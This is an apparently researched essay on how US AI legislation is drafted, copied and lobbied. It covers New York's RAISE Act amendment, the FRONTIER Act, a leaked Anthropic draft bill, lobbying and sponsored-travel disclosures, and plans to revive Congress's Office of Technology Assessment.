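Some of these proposals moved quickly. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) listed Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington among the states that had already enacted chatbot rules, although Transformer had expected Nebraska's bill to die in committee. According to *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the new laws differ most in which chatbots they cover. IAPP puts Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska in the broadest of three groups because their definitions start with any conversational AI service open to the public. This grouping is based on the opening definitions, and later exemptions can still exclude the services that most people use.

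### New York copies California

The amendment to New York's RAISE Act is the clearest case of copying, because nobody disputes the source of its text. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature quickly revise it. New York governors can negotiate such "chapter amendments" privately with a bill's sponsors. On January 8, 2026, the sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, introduced a 455-line amendment, more than twice as long as the law it would replace.

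The San Francisco Public Press, a non-profit newsroom, compared the amendment with California's SB 53 and found that the provisions New York took from it matched the original by about 95 percent. That figure does not cover the rest of the amendment. Just 12 copied lines changed the reporting rule.

| Provision | RAISE Act as signed | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What a company must report | A "safety incident", including the theft of a model's weights | A "critical safety incident"; a theft counts once it causes death or injury |
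| Deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, against 15 days in California |
| Companies covered | A test based on the cost of training | More than $500 million in gross revenue |
| Maximum fine, first and repeat violations | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
| Releasing a potentially unsafe model | Prohibited | No prohibition |

A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it work, and someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Under the original text, a company that discovered such a theft would have had to tell the state within 72 hours. Under the amendment it could wait, unless it judged that the theft posed a "catastrophic risk", meaning the potential for at least 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Gounardes and Bores presented the 72-hour deadline as a victory, and it is much shorter than California's, but the amendment narrowed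 the definition of the event that triggers it. The added word "critical" would barely affect the results of a sentence-matching program.

In the last weeks before California passed SB 53, the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, accepted amendments that relaxed the reporting rules, cut the fines and dropped outside audits, after technology lobbyists had complained about earlier drafts. So wording that the industry preferred reached New York through California's law and the New York governor's office. The Public Press attributes this to a lobbying campaign in both states. The timing fits that account, but the governor might also have wanted New York's rule to match California's so that companies would face a single standard.

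In this case the sponsors knew what they were giving up. Gounardes had considered California's condition on stolen weights a dangerous flaw, and a spokesman said the senator had written the original clause "to close a loophole". Gounardes said of Hochul's office, "We could not get them to see our point of view on that", and he accepted the amendment to get the bill signed. The amendment isn't distortion by the test of whether the sponsor can say what a clause exempts.

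The legislature received 79 letters about the RAISE Act, 73 of them in support. The governor later negotiated a deal that replaced the text those letters addressed. The sponsors' press release on the day of signing did not mention the deal.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Congress produced a more open example in the same year. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, so companies, unions and state officials could object to a clause before the bill existed. But on June 8, four days after a group of House Democrats rejected the draft, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House and congressional leaders were working on a separate effort to override state AI laws. Axios judged that the Obernolte-Trahan proposal wasn't the likely vehicle for AI policy in that Congress.

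The two representatives still introduced a bill based on the draft in July, the FRONTIER Act. It would require outside evaluators to assess the most capable models, under federal standards and licensing, and would override the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois while leaving child safety laws alone. Anyone can compare the June and July texts to see what changed, but not who asked for each change, because comments on a discussion draft go to the sponsors' offices rather than to a public docket.

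In October the FRONTIER Act was still the main AI safety bill before Congress. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless this one becomes law before early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again under a new majority. A sponsor who starts again could still use the existing text, which critics have already examined.

### A draft from Anthropic

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a competing draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating on Capitol Hill. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, examined a copy that was spreading on LinkedIn but could not confirm who wrote it. The copy never mentioned Anthropic. Each of its 37 pages was marked privileged and confidential, the findings section was empty, and three possible titles were still in brackets.

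The draft would put the Commerce Department in charge of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Outside evaluators would assess each one every 180 days, and a federal court in Washington could suspend a model for an initial 45 days. States would lose the power to set their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and evaluation.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would let the government block a model only if a threat was imminent, passed a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would also let the developer pay its evaluator, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

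The 50-person threshold shows how copied wording, even when nearly unchanged, can serve a new purpose. In California's law, it helps determine when a company has to plan for a risk or report one. In Anthropic's draft, it would determine when the government may ask a court to stop a model. If officials expected an attack to kill 40 people, California's threshold would spare the company some paperwork, while the draft's would deny the government this way of blocking the release.

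Much of the criticism came from people who usually want the same things as Anthropic. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared Anthropic's bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act on two main points. First, evaluators could certify themselves, with no licence or federal standards to meet. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that the evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Second, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators.

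Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft directs the court to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of letting the model run. Because the draft would also bar state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, he thought it would probably make stopping a model harder than it is under existing law. Hashim did find some improvements on the FRONTIER Act in the provisions on company security, containment failures and the automation of AI research.

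Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's published policy ideas written as a bill, and that it had shared the draft with a few of them. He promised to rewrite the preemption section so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut a model down. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply at length.

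He was less willing to compromise on blocking. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial, so a court should apply a meaningful standard, though one low enough for the government to use that power when needed. He said the company had taken the risk threshold directly from California law and that it was probably time to revisit the threshold.

Mowshowitz thought this missed the point. Cimino had compared the court procedure with emergency action on workplace hazards, but Mowshowitz noted that the workplace law lets officials get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He wanted the government to be able to take down a dangerous model first and argue the case afterwards, because some mistakes with advanced AI can't be undone. Anthropic could reply that the government might use that power to punish a company it disliked, a danger Mowshowitz also takes seriously.

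In December the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that some congressional offices had asked for the language, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He said that his team had gone too far by producing a complete document, which he had not read himself, and that its wording on preemption was too broad.

The preemption clause in Anthropic's leaked draft went further than Anthropic says it intended, which is awkward for the view that outside drafts bring expertise. If an office had introduced the text unchanged, its sponsor might have relied on Anthropic to know what the clause would override. After the leak, dozens of specialists read the clause over a weekend and found the problem, as a drafting meeting might have. They couldn't have done so if the draft had stayed with a few offices.

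### The case for borrowing

Lawmakers have good reasons to start from someone else's text. Uniform rules help both the companies that sell the same product in every state and the people who enforce the rules. Chandler Morse, the Workday executive who led its outreach to states, told Maryland lawmakers that without a common model the whole approach could "collapse under its own weight". A part-time legislator with no staff may write a better bill by adapting one that lawyers have already checked than by starting from scratch.

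Supporters' claim that copying also spreads tested language is only partly true for AI. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's sponsors introduced their copy of it one week later, before any regulator could have learned whether the reporting rule worked. The chatbot bills followed an Oregon measure that had only just passed. Legislative lawyers and lobbyists had argued over the wording in each case, which catches some mistakes but doesn't show what the law does once it is in force.

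Advocacy groups write model bills, as companies do. The Communications Workers of America, a union, publishes *Model legislation on AI in the workplace* (2026), which lists the "Workday Bills" under the heading "Bad Legislation to be aware of". Consumer groups have a model bill that would treat chatbots as products and set liability standards for them. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reported that lawmakers in Arizona and Vermont had introduced versions and that the groups were talking to legislators in eight more states. Arizona therefore had both a chatbot bill based on the consumer groups' model and one that Google supported, so legislators there could compare them.

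Anyone who objects to Workday's influence on principle would have to object to the union's too. The practical difference is that the union and the Lawyers' Committee published their templates, so opponents could read them before a sponsor picked them up, while Workday and Anthropic marked theirs confidential.

Sponsors can also turn down outside text or borrow only part of it. Morse testified in Maryland in October 2023, but no bill had appeared there when The Record published its story the following March. Georgia's chatbot bill left out the exemption that the other five bills shared. The Senate version of the Lawyers' Committee's text omitted the original's section on data security.

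But a sponsor has to notice a clause before refusing it. The House drafting office's "formatting only" track lets outside text through without legal review, and a state legislator may have nobody to ask. Software could help a little. Pham and colleagues also mapped how the definitions in a bill refer to one another, and found three in the AI Civil Rights Act that form a loop, each depending on the next. A loop may need only a clearer sentence, or it may leave a gap that a company could use. A staffer could run that check on a borrowed bill in an afternoon, then ask whoever supplied the text what the definitions leave out.

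How much the public can learn about a draft's origins depends on the sponsor. When California assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced her bill on automated decisions in 2024, her press release quoted Morse saying that Workday was "pleased to have contributed to its development". A year later, the Public Press asked for Wiener's correspondence with industry over SB 53. His office did not respond, and legislative officials declined to release it. California's open records law for the legislature exempts lawmakers' correspondence, so any letter in which someone requested the late changes can stay private.

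## What lobbying and travel records show about influence

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbyists to report each quarter who hired them, what the work cost and which subjects they raised. House and Senate rules also require staff to disclose trips that outsiders pay for. Journalists and campaigners use these records to estimate how much influence AI companies have. The records are good evidence of who tried to reach Congress, but they contain very little about what anyone told a lawmaker, and letters between lobbyists and lawmakers can stay private.

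### What a lobbyist has to report

A lobbying firm files a separate report for each client, and a company with its own lobbyists files one for itself. Each quarterly report gives the lobbying income or spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000, and the subjects lobbied on, with bill numbers where practicable. It names each lobbyist, along with any recent jobs in Congress or senior posts in the executive branch, and lists the chambers and agencies contacted. Lobbyists don't have to name the member or aide they met, disclose whether the client supported a bill, or attach the briefing paper, slides or draft text they handed over.

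Many people who brief Congress never appear in a lobbying report. The Act covers people who make more than one lobbying contact for a client and, over three months, spend at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying. A company's chief scientist who explains a model to a committee twice a year would normally fall outside it. According to ProPublica, lobbying is also exempt below $3,000 a quarter for a lobbying firm and $13,000 for an organisation with its own lobbyists, and both thresholds rise with inflation.

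Other exemptions cover much of the technical knowledge that reaches Congress. Published reports, committee testimony and written answers to an official's request for specific information don't count as lobbying contacts. A think tank can therefore supply the main idea of a bill through a public paper without filing anything. If an aide asks a company how much computation its latest model took, the company's written answer is exempt too.

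The Act also doesn't cover most public relations work and strategic advice. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives the example of TurbineOne, a defence AI company that works with the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners on its AI messaging. Forbes Tate isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so nobody has to disclose the fees.

### One filing, line by line

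The report that Anthropic (2026) filed on April 20 for the first quarter of the year is more detailed than many.

| Line | What Anthropic entered | What a reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Expenses | $1,560,000, calculated by "Method A" | How much went on each subject |
| General subjects | Computer industry; science and technology; defence | Which of them took most of the time |
| Specific issues | The same 16 entries under the first two subjects, and 11 of them again under defence | What the company asked for |
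| Bills | Several, including the AI OVERWATCH Act, on export controls and model distillation | Whether the company wanted them to pass |
| Lobbyists | The same seven people under all three subjects | Who talked to whom, and about what |
| Government bodies | The House, the Senate and the White House Office | Which members, committees or aides |

Anthropic reported under Method A, which uses the Act's own definition of lobbying. A filer may instead use definitions from tax law, which cover different activities, so two companies that did the same work could report different sums. According to ProPublica, some organisations also include spending that doesn't belong in the report, such as the cost of lobbying state governments.

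The entry closest to the disputes over compute thresholds and preemption is "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards". A company could use that wording whether it wanted Congress to override every state AI law or leave them all alone. The public learned what Anthropic wanted on preemption only when Politico published the company's draft bill in October.

The lobbyists' names are more informative. Three of the seven were new to Anthropic's reports, and only those three declared past government jobs. One had been deputy chief of staff to a House member until that January. Another had worked for one senator for twelve years and then spent a year as the White House's liaison to the Senate. This fits Bertrand and colleagues' finding that lobbyists earn a premium more consistently for connections than for expertise, though a former aide may also know a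 subject well.

Other filers give less detail. One *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed on July 17, lists 15 bills and two general topics under trade, most of them about chips and exports. Under consumer issues, its entry on AI is only "Issues related to artificial intelligence", although the filer's lobbyists raised the consumer issues it lists with both chambers and nine executive offices. The report covers the quarter in which the Great American AI Act came out as a discussion draft, which has no bill number for even a careful filer to enter.

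A shorter *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed on July 8, has the opposite problem. It names seven bills, including the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority for advanced chips. Chip sellers and their American customers have opposite interests in that bill, but either could have filed the same entry, so the report doesn't show which side the client took. One of the client's three lobbyists was a congressman until 2023.

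### How much AI lobbying there is

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that wants stricter AI rules, published a widely cited type of count in *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026). It searched House lobbying records for AI, data centres, autonomous vehicles and a few related terms such as facial recognition, and counted every lobbyist who reported any of these at least once in the year. OpenSecrets, a non-profit that tracks money in politics, counted clients and reports instead, in an analysis that Truthout also ran as *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*. Bloomberg Government added up what outside lobbying firms earned from reports that contained any of its keywords, which range from "AI" to "robotics" and "smart glasses".

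*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), totalled the lobbying spending that three AI companies reported for the latest quarter.

| Source | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Tanglis and O'Grady | 3,570 lobbyists in 2025, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists | Anyone who reported an AI-related issue at least once |
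| Truthout | 774 organisations and more than 3,500 reports in 2025 | Clients and reports that mention AI |
| Bloomberg Government | Almost $130 million in 2025 | Fees to outside firms, with companies' own lobbyists left out |
| POGO | About $7.5 million from July to September 2026 | All federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, on any subject |

Every measure is rising quickly. The three companies that POGO tracked spent 23 percent more than in the previous quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier. The share of lobbyists who reported AI issues was 11 percent in 2022. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta still outspends each of the AI laboratories, at $5.9 million in the third quarter, about the same as the $5.99 million it spent in the second. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives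 the second-quarter figure and lists children's online safety and privacy among Meta's subjects, so Meta's total covers more than AI lobbying.

Figures from different reports can't safely be joined into one trend, even when they come from the same publisher. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) uses a Bloomberg Government analysis to put AI lobbying revenue at more than $53 million in the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent from a year earlier, which implies about $39 million in the first quarter of 2025. But Bloomberg Government had earlier called a smaller figure, $37.2 million in the last quarter of 2025, a record, so the two analyses must have counted different things.

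Adding a company's lobbying spending to its lobbying firms' income can also overstate the total. An organisation's own figure is meant to include what it pays outside firms, as LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* explains. Oprysko reported that Anthropic spent $490,000 on outside firms in the first quarter, which should already be part of its $1.56 million. Adding the two would overstate Anthropic's spending by nearly a third.

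### Why a keyword count runs high

Public Citizen's 26 percent figure is accurate for what it measures, but it doesn't mean that a quarter of Washington lobbying concerns AI. A lobbyist with 20 clients is counted if one of them mentions AI in one calendar quarter. Tanglis and O'Grady say that these lobbyists also work on many other issues.

The share is much smaller with other denominators. LegiList counted 20,123 organisations that lobbied the federal government in 2025. OpenSecrets counted 774 that lobbied on AI and Public Citizen counted 1,024, which is about 4 or 5 percent of that total. LegiList also puts lobbying firms' total fees for the year at about $2.8 billion, so Bloomberg Government's $130 million is a little under 5 percent.

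Even 5 percent of fees is probably too high, because firms don't divide their income by subject. *Feeling the Elephant*, a blog post by cainhillier on what lobbying records can show, examines a filing that reports $60,000 Microsoft paid an outside firm in late 2024. The filing lists AI alongside cloud computing, supply chains, privacy, surveillance law, liability for online speech, antitrust and two patent bills. A keyword method assigns the whole $60,000 to AI, but if the firm had split its time evenly among the nine or so subjects, AI's share would have been under $7,000.

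Defence contractors show the same effect on a larger scale. Lockheed Martin spent $15.7 million on lobbying in 2025, and one of its entries on military spending listed AI alongside hypersonic missiles, munitions and the F-35 fighter. OpenSecrets concluded that such companies were partly updating their vocabulary, so some of the growth in AI lobbying since 2022 is existing work described in new terms.

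Some of the other lobbying has little to do with regulation. Oprysko reported that many first-time clients weren't necessarily trying to advance a particular bill, and that some wanted to sell AI tools to the government. Coretsu, a start-up with such a product, paid five outside firms $610,000 in the first quarter of 2026, more than any other client except Microsoft. Other clients lobby against AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection, paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025.

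Companies and their trade groups still accounted for 82 percent of the 6,110 pairings of a lobbyist with a client that Tanglis and O'Grady counted for 2025. This supports Hall and Deardorff's worry about who can afford to help a legislator, but not Public Citizen's stronger claim that the surge in lobbyists "has effectively throttled" federal regulation, since a count of lobbyists can't show why a bill failed.

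### Why the records also miss influence

A keyword search of lobbying filings misses work that filers describe in other words. Public Citizen gives the example of a company that lobbies about data centres but reports "energy infrastructure". Searches can also return irrelevant filings. When cainhillier looked for lobbying on federal preemption of state AI laws, nearly all the matches before mid-2025 concerned banks and other financial institutions. Searching for "safety" had a similar problem, because some filers used the word to mean protecting children online and others to mean preventing AI systems from escaping control.

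Some influence also falls outside the Act. According to Tanglis and O'Grady, data centre companies have turned to the stakeholder process that helps set rules for regional electricity markets, where a former federal energy regulator's consulting firm represents them. Fellowships, campaign donations and most think-tank grants also don't appear in lobbying reports.

cainhillier thinks the volume of filings strengthens the case that large technology companies flood congressional staff with information. But a filing records that contact took place, and a company can send many lobbyists to repeat a short message. Tran and colleagues found no flood of research from businesses in comments to federal agencies, where the documents are public. The lobbying records can't settle whether meetings in Congress follow the same pattern.

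### Trips that outsiders pay for

Travel records, unlike lobbying reports, name the aide. A House staffer must get approval from the House Committee on Ethics before accepting a sponsored trip, and must file a disclosure within 15 days of returning, along with a form the sponsor fills in.

On March 30, the House Committee on Ethics (2026) approved a committee aide's trip to "The Future of AI", a seminar that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was holding from March 31 to April 2 for senior congressional staff who work on AI. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which supports scientific research, funded the seminar. In the invitation, which is included in the approval file, MIT offered to pay for travel and hotels and promised faculty talks, time for questions and tours of two laboratories. The file also lists many House aides from both parties' offices, apparently the people MIT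 had invited.

The file gives the date, host, funder and subject of the event, which is more than the public can learn about an ordinary meeting in the aide's office. It doesn't show what the professors said about AI or what the aide thought of it. MIT has its own interests, since it depends on federal research money and its Washington office helped organise the event. But its income depends less directly on the content of AI safety law than an AI developer's does.

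Industry runs similar trips. In May 2026 the ITI Institute took a dozen aides to Austin for three days of tours, dinners and briefings with executives from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and others. The institute's parent is a trade association, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI). House rules generally allow organisations that employ lobbyists, other than universities, to pay only for one-day events. This gives trade associations a reason to run longer trips through a separate non-profit.

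Shaw reported that the guests included senior lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI, an aide to the Republican whip, and the legislative directors of Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, who help lead the House Democrats' AI task force. Four days after the aides came home, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws for three years and which ITI praised.

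The sequence is weak evidence that the trip changed the text, though it looks suspicious. The draft ran to 269 pages and can hardly have been written in four days. Well before the trip, in December 2025, ITI's chief executive had publicly urged President Trump and Congress to override state AI laws, according to MLex's *Information Technology Industry Council calls for state AI law preemption, US 'standard'* (2025). House Republicans had tried to do so seven months before that. The coming bill may also have determined when the trip took place, because a trade association that knows a bill is coming has good reason to schedule its trip just before.

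A reporter who looked for an AI bill soon after each trip would often find one by chance. Members of Congress had introduced at least 99 AI-related bills by late October 2026, POGO noted, citing the American Action Forum, a think tank. That is about one every six or seven days. If the bills arrived at random, any four-day stretch would have had roughly a 45 percent chance of containing at least one. Few of those bills mattered as much as the Great American AI Act, so this coincidence is less likely than that.

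If the sponsors' working drafts from April and May survive, a better test would be to compare them and see whether any clause the Austin hosts wanted appeared only after the trip. The trip might also have affected the advice the aides later gave their own members on the draft or on the FRONTIER Act that followed it in July, but no public record would show that.

### Whether contact changes what staff believe

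*Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2019) is the best-known study of whether staff who meet interest groups perceive public opinion differently, though it isn't about AI. Its 2016 survey asked chiefs of staff and legislative directors to estimate what share of people in the member's district or state supported five policies: background checks for gun buyers, limits on carbon dioxide, a higher minimum wage, more spending on infrastructure, and repeal of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law.

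To check the answers, they needed to know what people in each district thought, but no national poll has enough respondents in every district. They therefore used a large opinion survey to estimate how views vary with characteristics such as age, race and education, then combined those estimates with the make-up of each district's population.

Congressional aides often misjudged their constituents' opinions. About nine in ten Americans supported background checks, but 92 percent of the aides underestimated support among their own constituents. These included every Republican aide and more than 85 percent of the Democrats, the three researchers wrote in the New York Times in 2018. The average aide thought only a minority wanted limits on carbon dioxide, when a majority did. Across the five issues, Democratic aides' guesses were on average about 13 percentage points closer to the truth than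 Republican aides' guesses.

Aides who relied more on conservative and business groups for policy information had a less accurate picture of public opinion. Their own views also distorted that picture, since aides tended to assume that constituents agreed with them.

These results suggest that an office's contacts and beliefs are correlated, but not that the contacts cause the beliefs. A member's conservative politics, for example, could lead the office both to prefer meeting business groups and to overestimate how conservative its voters are. The aides also reported their own contacts and may not have remembered every meeting accurately.

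Only 101 aides answered, fewer than one in ten of those the researchers approached. In a random sample of that size, a figure near 50 percent would have a margin of error of about ten points either way. The low response rate is a bigger problem, because aides who made time for an academic survey may differ from those who didn't. The 92 percent on gun checks is high enough that a modest bias wouldn't change the conclusion. The link with interest groups is less certain, because it depends on comparing smaller groups within the 101.

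### Subsidy, capture or neither

The survey fits the critics' account a little better than the subsidy model, in which lobbyists supply work to allies without changing their minds. If meetings with business groups distorted aides' ideas about voters, those groups would be providing more than free labour. But Hall and Deardorff also expect groups to seek out offices that already agree with them, which would produce the same correlation without changing anyone's beliefs. The randomised experiments by Camp and colleagues are better evidence about cause, and they gave little sign that lobbyists' information changed legislators' public positions.

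The survey also doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, because it didn't examine whether any policy changed or whether the groups intended to mislead. An aide who misjudges voters may still understand the technical issue. For AI, beliefs about what a model can do, how reliable a safety test is, or whether a watermark survives editing may matter more. Nobody has published a comparable survey of those beliefs among congressional staff.

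Researchers could study seminars and trips that already take place. If, hypothetically, 60 aides applied for 30 places at a seminar and the organisers drew lots, a researcher could ask all 60 the same questions before the event and three months after it. Some would be factual questions on which specialists agree, such as whether a compute threshold measures danger directly. Others would be disputed policy questions in which the sponsor has a stake, such as whether federal law should override state rules.

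The main views of lobbying predict different answers:

- If outside groups lend expertise, the aides who attended should do better on the factual questions, whoever paid.
- If sponsors shape beliefs, aides should move towards the sponsor's position on the disputed questions, perhaps without learning many facts.
- If lobbying is a subsidy, neither set of answers should change much, but the offices that attended should do more work on AI bills they already favoured.

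One seminar would be too small a sample. If half the aides who stayed behind answered a factual question correctly, about 75% of those who attended would have to do so before a researcher could rule out chance with reasonable confidence. With five seminars of the same size, that figure would fall to about 61%. The study would also need both kinds of host, because a result from MIT's seminar wouldn't show the effect of three days with Google and Nvidia. A university might agree to fill its places by lottery, but a trade association that chooses guests for the committees they serve would have to give up the main advantage of the trip to do so.

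## Whether in-house experts would change what lawmakers hear

An aide who learns about AI from Google executives in Austin may have no expert on Congress's own staff to ask. Many people who study Congress think this lack of in-house experts explains most of the influence that outside groups have. They argue that companies, donors and parties filled the gap left when Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and cut other expert staff. If they are right, hiring experts would do more good than stricter rules for lobbyists or fellowships.

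The Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, made the case for in-house expertise in *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (2023). It cites a 2016 survey in which 81 percent of senior congressional staff called access to high-quality, nonpartisan policy expertise very important, but only 24 percent were very satisfied with what they had. Between 1994 and 2015, the Congressional Research Service lost more than 27 percent of its employees, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, lost nearly 35 percent.

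The survey covered policy in general and is ten years old, but the complaint persists. In the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), Kate Kohn quotes Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, as saying that Congress must "dramatically increase the base knowledge" of its members to legislate meaningfully on AI.

Staff also seem to trust Congress's support agencies more than their political allies. The Brennan Center cites research in which even the most ideological staffers trusted these agencies twice as much as outside sources that shared their politics. A Republican office that distrusts the science association behind the 2023 AI fellows might accept the same facts from the Congressional Research Service.

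The Belfer Center study of more than 140 people gave a slightly different explanation, that Congress is one of the most advised bodies in the world but receives more advice than it can absorb. If so, Congress needs experts to read advice at least as much as it needs them to write it. The study recommended a new support agency, more technical staff in members' offices and committees, and bigger budgets to keep them.

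### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, when it was more worried about depending on the president than on industry. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) quotes a senator's complaint from 1963 that committees took their expert advice from "the very scientists who will spend the money". The same complaint could be made today about AI companies. Industry also had fears about the new agency, which some critics called an "Office of Technology Harassment", according to The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*.

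A committee chair could request a study, either alone or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. The office's director and its governing board could also propose studies, and the board decided which ones went ahead. The board had six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party, and its chairmanship alternated between the two chambers.

Staff then assembled a panel of experts and interested parties, which met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Assessment Process*, staff sought a wide range of views and did not try to get the panel to agree. Outside experts reviewed the report, the board authorised its release, and every member of Congress received a summary. A full assessment took one to two years, and nearly 5,000 outsiders took part in the office's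 work each year.

Over 23 years the office produced about 750 documents, including full assessments, background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings. By the end it had a staff of about 200 and cost about $22 million a year.

Its 1984 report *Acid Rain and Transported Air Pollutants* illustrates the method. It weighed the risk of environmental damage against the risk of spending heavily on controls that might achieve little. It then set out options for Congress, such as requiring cuts in emissions, adding lime to acidified lakes and changing the federal research programme, and left the choice to members. The Brennan Center credits the office's staff with helping committees in both chambers understand what different clean air provisions would do.

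Comparing options preserves caveats that a recommendation can leave out, because the analyst has to explain when each option would be the better choice.

### Why neutrality didn't save it

The Office of Technology Assessment had a rough first decade. Erica Goldman recounts in *Demand is the Hard Part* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) that by 1977 its first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a New York Times columnist had accused Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office. Board members had their own aides working inside it. The next director, Russell Peterson, drew up his own list of priorities and lasted less than a year. John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, kept the office out of partisan fights and refused to endorse bills, and the board stopped choosing the office's staff and panels.

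Bimber, in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), argues that the office stayed neutral to survive. Scholars had mostly studied experts in the executive branch, where an adviser serves one president and gains by being useful to him. But the office served many committees, whose chairs disagreed, and a board split equally between the parties. A report that took sides would have pleased one client and angered another who also controlled the office's budget.

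The office still gave unwelcome advice. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter on President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Carter judged the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence "so remote that it should not serve as the basis of public expectation". The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper, but the office declined. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some of the office's staff of putting politics ahead of balance. It also said the three analysts Gibbons picked to review the paper were unsympathetic to missile defence.

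In 1995 a new Republican majority wanted to shrink government, starting with Congress itself. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the bill that defunded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), praised its work but said that GAO and the Congressional Research Service could do the same job. Bimber argues that OTA was cut because it had a less formal role in lawmaking than they did. Many bills needed a cost estimate from the Congressional Budget Office, but none needed an OTA report to advance.

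The office's neutrality had left it with few enemies but nobody willing to fight for it, according to a 2019 Cato Unbound essay with the same title as Esterling's book, *The Political Economy of Expertise*. The essay quotes historian Gregory Kunkle, who wrote in 1995 that an office that avoided controversy to prove it was unbiased "risks becoming invisible".

Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) instead blames a political grudge for the office's closure, while Goldman blames a lack of demand, because too few members ever used it. If the cause was a grudge, Congress only has to fund the office again to bring it back. If it was weak demand, a faithful copy would probably fail too. Only committee chairs could ask the office for help, so it was never likely to build a wide following.

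### What Congress has now

GAO set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team in 2019. According to the Brennan Center, it had 49 staff then and 157 by August 2023. That is more than the 143 permanent employees Congress allowed OTA in its last decade, so the claim that Congress has no technology experts of its own is out of date. The comparison slightly overstates the GAO team's relative size, since its staff also help oversee science programmes and OTA relied heavily on contractors.

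Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that the team is "better than nothing" but no replacement for OTA. Unlike OTA, the team has no governing board of members of Congress, so few members have a personal stake in its work.

The GAO team has written carefully about AI. It published a two-page explainer on generative AI in June 2023 and later a series of longer assessments. In its April 2025 assessment of AI's environmental and human effects, the team told Congress that companies generally don't report how much energy and water their models use, so outside estimates are uncertain. Like an OTA report, the assessment offered policy options, including making no change.

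The Congressional Research Service has published primers on AI and comparisons of how different governments regulate it. These help staffers who are new to the subject, but the Service has to cover every subject before Congress. Committee staff are more involved in drafting legislation, but few have technical training. According to the Brennan Center, only 2 percent of congressional staff have doctorates, though having a doctorate is a crude measure of whether someone can read an AI paper.

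### The plans to bring it back

On October 29, 2026, five House members introduced a bill to revive the office as the Congressional Office of Technology. One sponsor, Sean Casten, says he trusts himself to evaluate energy technologies but not cybersecurity (U.S. Representative Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026). The office would have to answer members' questions within two weeks and could borrow scientists from universities, research groups or industry for up to a year (Will, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, 2026).

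A rival plan, the *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026*, would build on GAO by writing its existing team into law. This draft bill comes from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which also proposes the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* to create a small advisory office that would direct members' questions to the right agency.

| Office or plan | What it does or would do | Money a year |
|---|---|---|
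| OTA in 1995 | Long assessments for committees | About $22 million, or $45 million in today's dollars |
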